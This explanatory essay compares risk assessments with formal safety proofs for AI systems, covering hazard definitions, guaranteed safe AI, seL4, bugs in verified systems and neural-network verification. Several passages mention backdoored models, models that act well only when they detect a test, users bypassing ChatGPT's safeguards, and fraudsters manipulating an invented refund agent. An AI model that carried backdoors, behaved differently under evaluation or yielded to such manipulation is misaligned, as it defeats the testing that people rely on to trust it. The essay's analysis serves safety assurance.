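# Risk assessments and proofs of safety: what each can and cannot establish about an AI system

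## What is the difference between assessing risk and proving safety?

A risk assessment is a structured procedure that turns evidence and judgement into a statement about risk, for use in a decision. A proof of safety, or formal guarantee, is a mathematical demonstration that a model of a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Both help people judge whether a technical system is fit to use, and both are older than today's AI systems. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) traces quantitative risk assessment to the Apollo space programme and nuclear power, and adapts it to general-purpose AI. The paper describes provable assurances as the most dependable kind, but concedes that no current method gives a complete guarantee for general-purpose AI systems.

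A company about to release an AI system tends to have several kinds of safety documentation. These may include test scores, an estimate from a quantitative risk model, a proof about one software component, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Each supports a different kind of conclusion, and explaining the differences requires a few terms from safety engineering.

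### Hazard and risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Safety engineers call the cause a hazard, meaning a condition or event that could lead to harm. They use "risk" for what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small on a liner, because the ship is a safeguard. More safeguards reduce the risk but, in Kaplan and Garrick's view, never to zero.

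Their definition of risk consists of the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers for one scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), in which s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick object to reducing this set to probability times consequence. An activity that kills one person every year and an activity with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing a thousand people both have an expected toll of one death a year, yet few people would call them the same risk. The definition is still in use. Paté-Cornell (2025) draws on it when she describes quantitative analysis as computing both the probability and the consequences of failure scenarios.

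*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies this vocabulary to AI. One example hazard is a language model generating biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. The paper rates the corresponding risk by severity ("critical") and likelihood ("occasional", a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10).

Any list of scenarios is finite, but there may be infinitely many ways for things to go wrong. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants, objected that it left out the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a category called "other", with its own probability. The evidence for estimating that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet. Adding the category acknowledges the missing scenarios but doesn't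 identify them, and Garrick later named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others.

### Specification, world model, verification and validation

A proof of safety needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Khlaaf gives the example of a rule that a driverless car must not cross a lane boundary if that would cause any other road user travelling at legal speeds to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Whether a car meets this rule depends on the other traffic, the road surface and the brakes, so a proof also relies on a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

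*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds a third component, a verifier, which produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, while harm usually depends on what those outputs cause.

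Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the model fit the real need and the real world. NASA describes verification as checking whether "the product was done right" and validation as checking whether "the right product was done", and warns that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation. For example, a car could obey the lane rule perfectly and still force a speeding motorcyclist off the road, because the rule protects only road users at legal speeds. Verification would not reveal this flaw because it doesn't check whether the rule is the right one.

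*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) says that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and traces the failures to the validation of safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, base this sweeping claim on industry experience and give no tally of accidents. Their typical case is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes that involved MCAS, an automatic flight-control function. The requirements did not address the hazard of a fault in a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. *System Validation*, an article in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, draws the contrast more starkly, saying that verification rests on truth and validation on value judgement.

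### Three kinds of conclusion

Statements about the safety of a system take three logical forms.

| Conclusion | Form | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Given this model and these assumptions, the specification holds. | An error in the proof. A false premise leaves the theorem true but makes it inapplicable to the real system. |
| Estimate | Given this evidence and this risk model, the probability is about p. | New evidence, even if all the earlier evidence was correct, or a fault in the risk model. |
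| Decision | This is safe enough to release. | A change in the facts, the benefits, the alternatives, or the level of risk that people will accept. |

A theorem and an estimate depend on their premises in different ways. If a deduction is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion must also be true. The conclusion still follows if more premises are added, a property logicians call monotonicity.

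Suppose a mathematician has proved the lane rule for a car from a model in which the brakes always respond within 0.2 seconds. New information about the weather or last year's accidents cannot invalidate the proof. If a report then shows that worn brakes take 0.4 seconds, the theorem is still true, but it is of no use for cars with worn brakes because the model is wrong about them. An engineer has to notice the mismatch and withdraw the bad premise, since the logic does not do this by itself.

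Inductive conclusions go beyond what their premises contain, and they are non-monotonic, which means that new information can overturn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, so one infers that Tweety flies. If one then learns that Tweety is a penguin, one has to withdraw that conclusion, even though both premises are still true.

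Numerical estimates of risk can change in the same way. An estimate is a conditional probability, P(H | E), the probability of harm H given the evidence E. When new evidence E′ arrives, the estimate becomes P(H | E and E′), which may be much higher or lower even if nothing in E was mistaken. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver ever having to intervene. One may infer that the vehicle probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. But human drivers may get used to such vehicles and begin to drive more aggressively around them. The test record would still be accurate, but it would no longer support the inference.

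Both a risk assessment and a proof of safety can conclude with a probability. A mathematician can prove that, within a given model, the probability of violating a specification is at most one in a million. The claim that the real system fails at most once in a million runs is an estimate, because it also requires evidence that the model matches the system.

Neither a risk assessment nor a proof of safety can establish by itself that a system is safe enough to release. If a system has an estimated one-in-a-million chance per year of killing someone, the case for releasing it needs a further premise, such as that this chance is tolerable in return for what the system does. No measurement can supply that premise, because tolerable risk is the level of risk that those entitled to decide accept in return for the benefit. Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation. In their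 view, a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less risk, while a much larger risk may be acceptable if it brings enough benefit. They therefore treat a risk analysis as always an input to a decision, alongside the options, their costs and their benefits.

A proof that a system satisfies its safety specification still relies on a judgement about acceptable risk, which somebody made when writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. In their definition, the specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. Even the use of 2 metres per second squared rather than 3 in the lane rule is a choice about how much disturbance other drivers should have to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby ask who makes such choices and under what circumstances, and they worry that work on AI safety has not spelled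 out which risks are tolerable.

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers divide the uncertainty in an estimate into aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes gives a false alarm. Analysts may not know how often it does so, and experiments can reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Even with a good figure for the rate, they still cannot tell whether a false alarm will occur today, because that is due to chance.

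A single probability may not show the difference. A fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads. So does a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, if we have no reason to favour either possibility. But one toss of the trick coin shows how every later toss will land, while a toss of the fair coin gives no information about later tosses.

Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. An analyst can then draw a curve showing the probability of each possible frequency. The curve for the fair coin is a single spike at 0.5, and the curve for the trick coin has two equal spikes, at 0 and 1.

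Anyone acting on an estimate needs to know whether its uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance or from chance. If ignorance makes the decision hard, it may be worth waiting to investigate. If chance does, the main remedy is to change the equipment, for example by installing a more reliable detector. The National Academies caution that more information sometimes increases uncertainty, because it can reveal sources of error that nobody had recognised.

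Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and as aleatory if not. A new measuring technique can therefore move an uncertainty from one class to the other. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that the two often occur together and interact in engineering structures.

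### The refund agent, an invented case

In this invented example, a firm is considering whether to let an AI agent issue refunds in 50,000 customer conversations a year. The agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text. A separate program, the guard, stands between the agent and the payment system, and engineers have proved that it blocks any single refund above 500 dollars. In 3,000 test conversations with ordinary customers, the agent made no wrong refunds. A risk model estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a ruinous fraud costing 10 million dollars. After subtracting losses from ordinary errors, the firm would gain 40,000 dollars a year from the launch.

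### What is at stake in confusing them

People who treat a score as a guarantee stop looking for hazards. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is in less danger than one who does not. A company that reads a high test score as proof of safety may drop the monitoring or the human reviewer that kept the risk low, and so increase the risk. Khlaaf sees a similar problem when people apply engineering terms loosely to AI. Terms that imply compliance with established safety properties can mislead people about what a system satisfies and give them "a false sense of safety".

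The opposite mistake is to disregard any evidence that falls short of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes toxicologists whose first tests of a substance give good grounds for suspecting harm but do not prove it scientifically. Scientists have reason to keep such a result out of textbooks, because their priority is to avoid claiming effects that do not exist. A regulator who applied the same standard would lose information that might have justified protective measures. When an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, hardly anyone would insist on proof before delaying the flight.

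A demand for proof of safety can discard evidence too. The critics of the reactor study would never trust an incomplete list of scenarios, but no analysis of any option can give a complete one. Kaplan and Garrick answered that the alternatives to nuclear power also have unlisted scenarios, so incompleteness alone cannot decide between the options. They were right, but their answer is a weaker defense of a new technology than it seems. By their own reasoning, years of experience without an unforeseen accident are evidence about the "other" category, and a long-established practice has more of those years than a system released last month. That is a reason for caution about the new system, but a rule of "proof or nothing" would exclude it because the evidence is incomplete.

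## What does a proof of safety establish?

A proof of safety establishes a claim that is conditional on a model and stated assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues set out what such a claim needs for an AI system in their guaranteed safe AI framework, which shows both the strength and the limits of a formal guarantee.

### The parts of a formal guarantee

Under Definition 3.1 of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", an AI system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee, and each of the three meets a criterion. The specification has to express society's criteria for risk. The verifier has to show, by a proof, a probability bound or something comparable, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model has to cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are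 relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the danger rather than understate it.

An appendix to the paper puts this into symbols.

- A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns the possible next states and observations, with their probabilities. If the modellers do not know which probabilities are right, m can return a whole set of candidates.
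- A specification ψ gives every pair of policy and world model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V computes that score, or a range that contains it.

The system is guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies within a range that the people in charge have declared permissible. For the refund agent, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that no single refund above 500 dollars is ever paid, and the permissible range could be exactly 1, or everything above 0.999999. The calculation depends on the real world only through m, so the verifier will return the same answer whether or not m describes the customers and the bank correctly.

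People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for each of them. The engineers who built the refund guard went further and proved that for every request r the agent could send, if the guard forwards r, the amount in r is at most 500 dollars. This theorem needs no model of the customers or of the language model, because it covers every possible request. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in all possible worlds at the top of their scale of world models. The guard's theorem reaches that level because it covers very little, just the number in one field of one message.

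### From certainty to a bound on probability

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system satisfies the specification for all inputs. If nobody can find one, a verifier may still produce a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation within the model. A weaker option is an estimate of such a bound that approaches the right value with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are tests, ranging from improvised to standardised and partly randomised. At levels 4 and 5, an automated tool searches for inputs that make the system fail. Tools at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and a level 8 tool also shows how much it has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that the probability is zero, and level 10 adds that a human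 can read and check the proof. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it.

Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how to convert a guarantee within the model into a bound for the real world in a simple case. Suppose a proof shows that a system satisfies its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then one should believe that the real system will satisfy the specification with probability at least

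(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each of the refund agent's 50,000 yearly conversations is a step and ε is one in a million, the result is about 95 percent for the year. If ε is one in 100,000, it is about 61 percent. The proof is the same in both cases, and only ε, which somebody has to estimate, differs.

### The case against relying on tests

Developers assess advanced AI models before release mainly through testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these methods find real faults, but argue that finding none does not justify high confidence in a model's safety. Testers may miss a serious fault, and a malicious developer can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave in response to a hidden trigger and is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing that trigger. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months,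 but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

These examples rest on the argument that test results carry over to ordinary use only if the situations in use resemble those in the test. An adversary looks for inputs that the testers did not try. A system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Circumstances also change over a long period, and the paper argues that powerful AI will speed up this change by creating unprecedented situations. Running more tests of the same kind does not show that the situations in use will resemble those in the test.

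Better methods weaken the assumption but don't remove it. If two detectors each miss at most one harmful input in n, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same input at most once in n². This is a large gain, but it depends on independence, and two detectors that learned from similar data may well fail on the same inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect the most capable systems to need a model-based approach. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a deeper theory, fewer than 0.4 percent collapsed per decade.

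The argument is convincing as a case against relying on a clean test record for a system that will face adversaries, but it is weaker as a case for proofs. Bridge engineers calculate loads and test materials, and very little of their work is proof in the sense of Definition 3.1. A world model also rests on assumptions about the world. The paper acknowledges this, but replies that every strategy for safe AI has to rely on such assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. That is an advantage over a test suite whose assumptions nobody has written down. However, an explicit assumption can still be false, and people usually find out by testing it.

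Even if a safety theorem is true, the system it describes can be unsafe for three reasons. The mathematical model may differ from the world, the proof checker or the code around the proved part may be faulty, or the specification may differ from what people wanted. There are documented cases of each.

### When the model differs from the world

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers have proved that its C code meets its specification, and for some processors they have extended the proof to the binary code that the machine executes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to apply to a real computer. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code have to be correct on ARM processors, and so do about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware has to work as the formal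 model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor have to be absent or well behaved, because such a device could overwrite the kernel.

The developers' proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. They know this assumption is false, because the model omits timing channels, which let an attacker infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but it rules out leaks only through the channels in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

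Much of the proof's usefulness also comes from its list of assumptions. Someone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. Further work can shorten the list but never empty it. Users of some processors no longer have to trust the compiler, because a tool verifies its output. But a cosmic ray can still change a bit in memory, and the seL4 developers conclude that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

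In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the term "program verification" relies on an ambiguity. One can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a causal system, and in Fetzer's view only experience can establish how a causal system behaves. He concluded that verification could not be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, summarises his charge against the field as a category error, the mixing of two kinds of knowledge.

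The article appeared in the leading magazine for computer scientists and caused an uproar. In a letter to the editor, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten researchers called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that the field had never claimed to give absolute guarantees about execution on hardware and had published careful accounts of its limits. They added that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

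In a response published beside the letter, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. He denied having called verification useless and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform. In a later online exchange, he insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

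In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation of the claim that no running program can ever be verified. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is true whatever happens, one step of logic shows that the program meets it, even when the program is running on a real machine. This refutes the claim, but only with a specification that requires nothing. Fetzer's argument still applies to any specification that requires something of the physical machine.

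The seL4 developers also hold the moderate form of Fetzer's thesis. They could still disagree with him about how much an inconclusive verification is worth, and his argument does little to settle that, because it applies to every use of mathematics in engineering, including uses that people rightly trust with their lives. The practical question is how many assumptions remain and how well engineers can check them. For a kernel, they mostly concern a processor and some low-level code, whereas for an AI agent that deals with the public, they may include how thousands of strangers behave.

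Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case the world must be predictable enough to model. This second answer is doubtful, because a planner has to predict only the course of events it is aiming for and can correct its plan along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every course of events that could end in harm. More persuasively, they suggest that operators monitor the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate and have a trustworthy backup ready to take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous.

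### When the checker or the surrounding code is faulty

According to *The very idea of program verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed in the late 1940s how to prove a small program correct. By the 1970s many researchers hoped to do the same for large programs. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that this hope rested on a mistake about why people believe proofs. They wrote that in mathematics a proof is only one step towards confidence. A social process settles the matter, as other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it and use its result. They expected no comparable process for proofs about programs. They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never return "verified" for a real program, because anything people build is imperfect if it is large enough.

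The prediction was wrong. Systems with tens of thousands of lines of code have since been verified, and a machine can check every step of a proof too tedious for a person to read. Isabelle/HOL, the main tool behind the seL4 proofs, requires users to trust only a small amount of its code, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. But confidence in such a result now depends on software and on the people who connect that software to everything else.

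In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or a machine crashes. The researchers found 16 bugs: eleven in the shim layer, the unverified code that links the verified part to the network and the disk; two in specifications; and three in verification tools. They spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers stay consistent, and found none.

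Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the system's environment. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not filter those characters out of user input, so a user could insert extra commands into a single request. Another Verdi server crashed while running code generated from a verified program. When a computer more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the server ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not account for.

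The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build script, which read the verifier's report only as far as the number of errors and missed a later line that would have reported a prover crash. After a crash, the script therefore accepted any program, even one that asserted an obvious falsehood. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Reversing the order of two checks in the script fixed the problem. The part of the verifier that does the logical reasoning had no known fault.

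This is good evidence for verification as well as a warning about it. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in every system. They attribute the contrast to redundancy, because a verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmers made a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or the verifier hides it. The study covers only three prototypes and cannot show how many bugs the researchers missed. It still supports testing the boundary between verified and unverified code, since the researchers' toolkit, which concentrates on that boundary, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

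Verified neural networks have this kind of boundary in their arithmetic. A network that classifies images is robust around a given image if no sufficiently small change to the pixels alters its answer. Many verifiers prove robustness as though the network calculated with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to use this rounding to attack verified networks.

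The researchers started with an image for which the verifier had certified the network as robust, and darkened it until it only just passed the check. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have made it fail. They then used the verifier to find the permitted variation of the darkened image that came closest to changing the network's answer, and altered its pixels by tiny random amounts until rounding errors changed the answer. The verifier had certified that no permitted variation would do this.

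Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, with five ways of running each network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. With the fastest but least precise calculation method, it succeeded on 25 of the 32 photographs. These figures show that someone who wants to defeat the guarantee can do so. They do not estimate how often a verified network errs in normal use, because the researchers deliberately pushed every image to the edge of the guarantee.

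Jia and Rinard reject using a safety margin to allow for rounding error, such as verifying robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999. Nobody has proved that the error stays within the margin, and some networks can make it much larger. They built such a network. A different verifier, which gives cautious answers and had resisted the first attack, certified the network as robust, but all five ways of running it produced a counterexample. A sound repair has to account for rounding both in the verifier and in the software that runs the network, so the guarantee may lapse when an operator moves the same network to a faster chip.

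### When the specification is not what people wanted

Suppose the refund guard has none of these faults. Its proof is correct, its tools work, and no payment can bypass it. A group of fraudsters then finds wording that persuades the agent to pay. Over some months they collect 20,000 refunds of exactly 500 dollars each, and the guard forwards every one. The firm has lost 10 million dollars, the ruinous fraud described in its risk model, although the theorem was true throughout.

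The engineers proved a limit on each refund, but the firm wanted a limit on its total losses. The proof is still useful because it rules out a single payment of 10 million dollars. A thief would need at least 20,000 transactions to steal that much, which gives somebody watching the total time to notice. This protection depends on the monitoring as well as the proof, and a firm that mistook the proof for a guarantee against fraud might not have set up the monitoring.

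One of IronFleet's specification bugs has the same form. A network can deliver the same message twice, and applications generally expect a system of this type to act on each request exactly once. IronFleet's code did so, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the system no longer removed duplicates, and it still passed verification. A payment service could meet such a specification and pay the same refund twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not understood the property they proved to include this requirement. Readers have to settle such a disagreement by discussing the specification, much as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought they had to discuss proofs, because no verifier can settle it. The seL4 developers also warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not cover.

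The firm could repair its specification by limiting total refunds to 10,000 dollars a day. The most it could lose through the guard in a year would then be 3.65 million dollars. However, the new rule depends on more of the machine working correctly, because the guard has to keep a running total. Verdi had a bug in which a server restarting after a crash could fail to open its saved records and carry on as if they did not exist. A guard with that bug could reset the day's total to zero. The rule would also block refunds to honest customers on the day of a product recall. The firm would have to use validation to judge whether 10,000 dollars is the right limit.

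Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, a requirement that is harder to write down than a limit in dollars. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure that normally goes along with harm, but a capable system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it and still give harmful advice.

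A practitioner with ten years' experience of statistical software made a related complaint in *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. He divided software errors into mistakes in the program and mistakes in the specification, and he could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. One programmer's memory is weak evidence, but the engineering of critical systems provides a stronger version of the point. Bloomfield and Rushby describe that engineering process in eight steps, which the table below applies to the refund agent.

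| Step | What engineers do | The refund agent | Counterpart in guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the setting, including people and other systems | Customers, fraudsters, staff, the bank | World model |
| 2. System requirements | State what the system is to achieve | Settle valid claims | None named |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm | Thousands of small fraudulent refunds | None named |
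| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and acceptable failure rates | Limits per refund and per day | Safety specification |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the constraints deal with every hazard | Compare the limits with known frauds | None named |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system is to work, and report any new hazards | Design of the guard and its running total | None named |
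| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it meets the safety requirements | The proof about the guard | Verifier |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all the steps together justify use | The case for launching the agent | None named |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failures in step 7 have not caused aircraft accidents, even though the industry carries out that step mainly by code review, static analysis (automated inspection of the code) and testing, with very little formal proof. They attribute the accidents, including the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, to failures in step 5, sometimes together with faults in the earlier steps or in the organisation. If they are right, formal proof would mainly have strengthened a step that aviation was already doing well.

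The lesson applies only partly to AI. Verification works in aviation because engineers understand in detail how their software operates. Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody understands systems built by machine learning this well, which makes steps 6 and 7 difficult for AI too. Their recommended workaround favours devices like the refund guard. Nuclear reactor operators can keep a reactor safe by monitoring a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without following every process in the core. Similarly, a simple, well-understood guard can keep a poorly understood system within safe limits, provided somebody has chosen the right limits.

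They object that guaranteed safe AI addresses only steps 1, 4 and 7. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps. They concede that the missing steps may be implicit. Dalrymple and colleagues give some support for that reading, since they call for a positive safety case and require the world model to cover all relevant effects of the system.

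However, the definition requires the model to cover only effects that are relevant to the specification. A hazard overlooked in the specification can therefore be missing from the world model too, without violating any of the three criteria. The refund guard's specification covers only the size of a single refund, so the number of refunds is not relevant to it. A world model that omits this number would satisfy the definition, and the verifier could not detect the fraud. That hazard has to be found in step 3, by somebody asking how a thief could steal a large sum 500 dollars at a time.

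## How much of an AI system can be proved safe today?

Researchers can prove exact statements about fairly small neural networks, and about the ordinary software around a model of any size. They can prove very little about how a large language model behaves. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a summary of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems. Its contributors included advocates of formal proof, such as Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped coordinate the writing, and David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop guarantees of this kind.

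Proving how a network will behave requires a network that verification tools can analyse and a specification they can check it against. Language models are too large for today's tools, and most of what people want from them has no exact specification.

### Bounding a network's output

A test shows what a network does with one input. A verifier can cover every input in a region, even if there are infinitely many, by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

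Consider a tiny network that measures how far two temperature sensors disagree. Its inputs, a and b, can each take any value from 2 to 4. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂

Each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero, as in many real networks. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 3.

The difference a − b is smallest when a is 2 and b is 4, and largest when a is 4 and b is 2, so it lies between −2 and 2. Replacing negative values with zero leaves h₁ between 0 and 2. The same range holds for h₂, and adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 3, because it allows for both hidden units reaching 2 at once, which would require a and b each to be greater than the other. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods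 "can make stupid mistakes" because they overestimate the possible outputs, but says they work well in practice.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2. If b is larger, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2. Either way, y is at most 2. The two cases cover every possible input, so this proves that y stays within the limit of 3.

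In the worst case, each unit whose sign is in doubt doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Modern verifiers avoid most of this work by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than plain ranges. They then split into cases only where the bound is still too loose. A loose bound can keep a verifier from proving a true statement, but it cannot lead the verifier to prove a false one unless the tool or its arithmetic contains an error. Jia and Rinard's rounding attack exploited such an arithmetic error.

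### Results from the 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs. The tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

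The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the main track, and a year later there were 24. The tools have also become much faster. One long-standing set concerns ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, a single problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the set, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

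The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on four of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

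Judging by the table, the number of parameters (the values a network learns in training) is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The largest image generator has far more parameters than either classifier, but only five of its inputs vary, so a proof has less to cover. This comparison is rough because the people who proposed the classifier problems had removed the easiest ones. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change.

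Most of the image problems concern robustness to small changes in the pixels. Even this modest property is hard to prove. For one set of problems, researchers trained classifiers to be easy to verify. One of them labelled 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would keep the right answer for 66 percent of the images if each pixel changed by at most 2/255 of the brightness scale. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. These proofs cover only small changes to particular test images. They don't guarantee that the network will label a new photograph correctly, and a wrong label can also be robust to small changes.

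The safety certificates for controllers come closer to what Dalrymple and colleagues mean by a proof of safety. Each certificate covers a controller together with a mathematical model of the machine it steers, and the property has to hold throughout a bounded space of states, not just near a few examples. Such proofs are possible because a few numbers describe each state, whereas no comparable description exists for a conversation with a customer.

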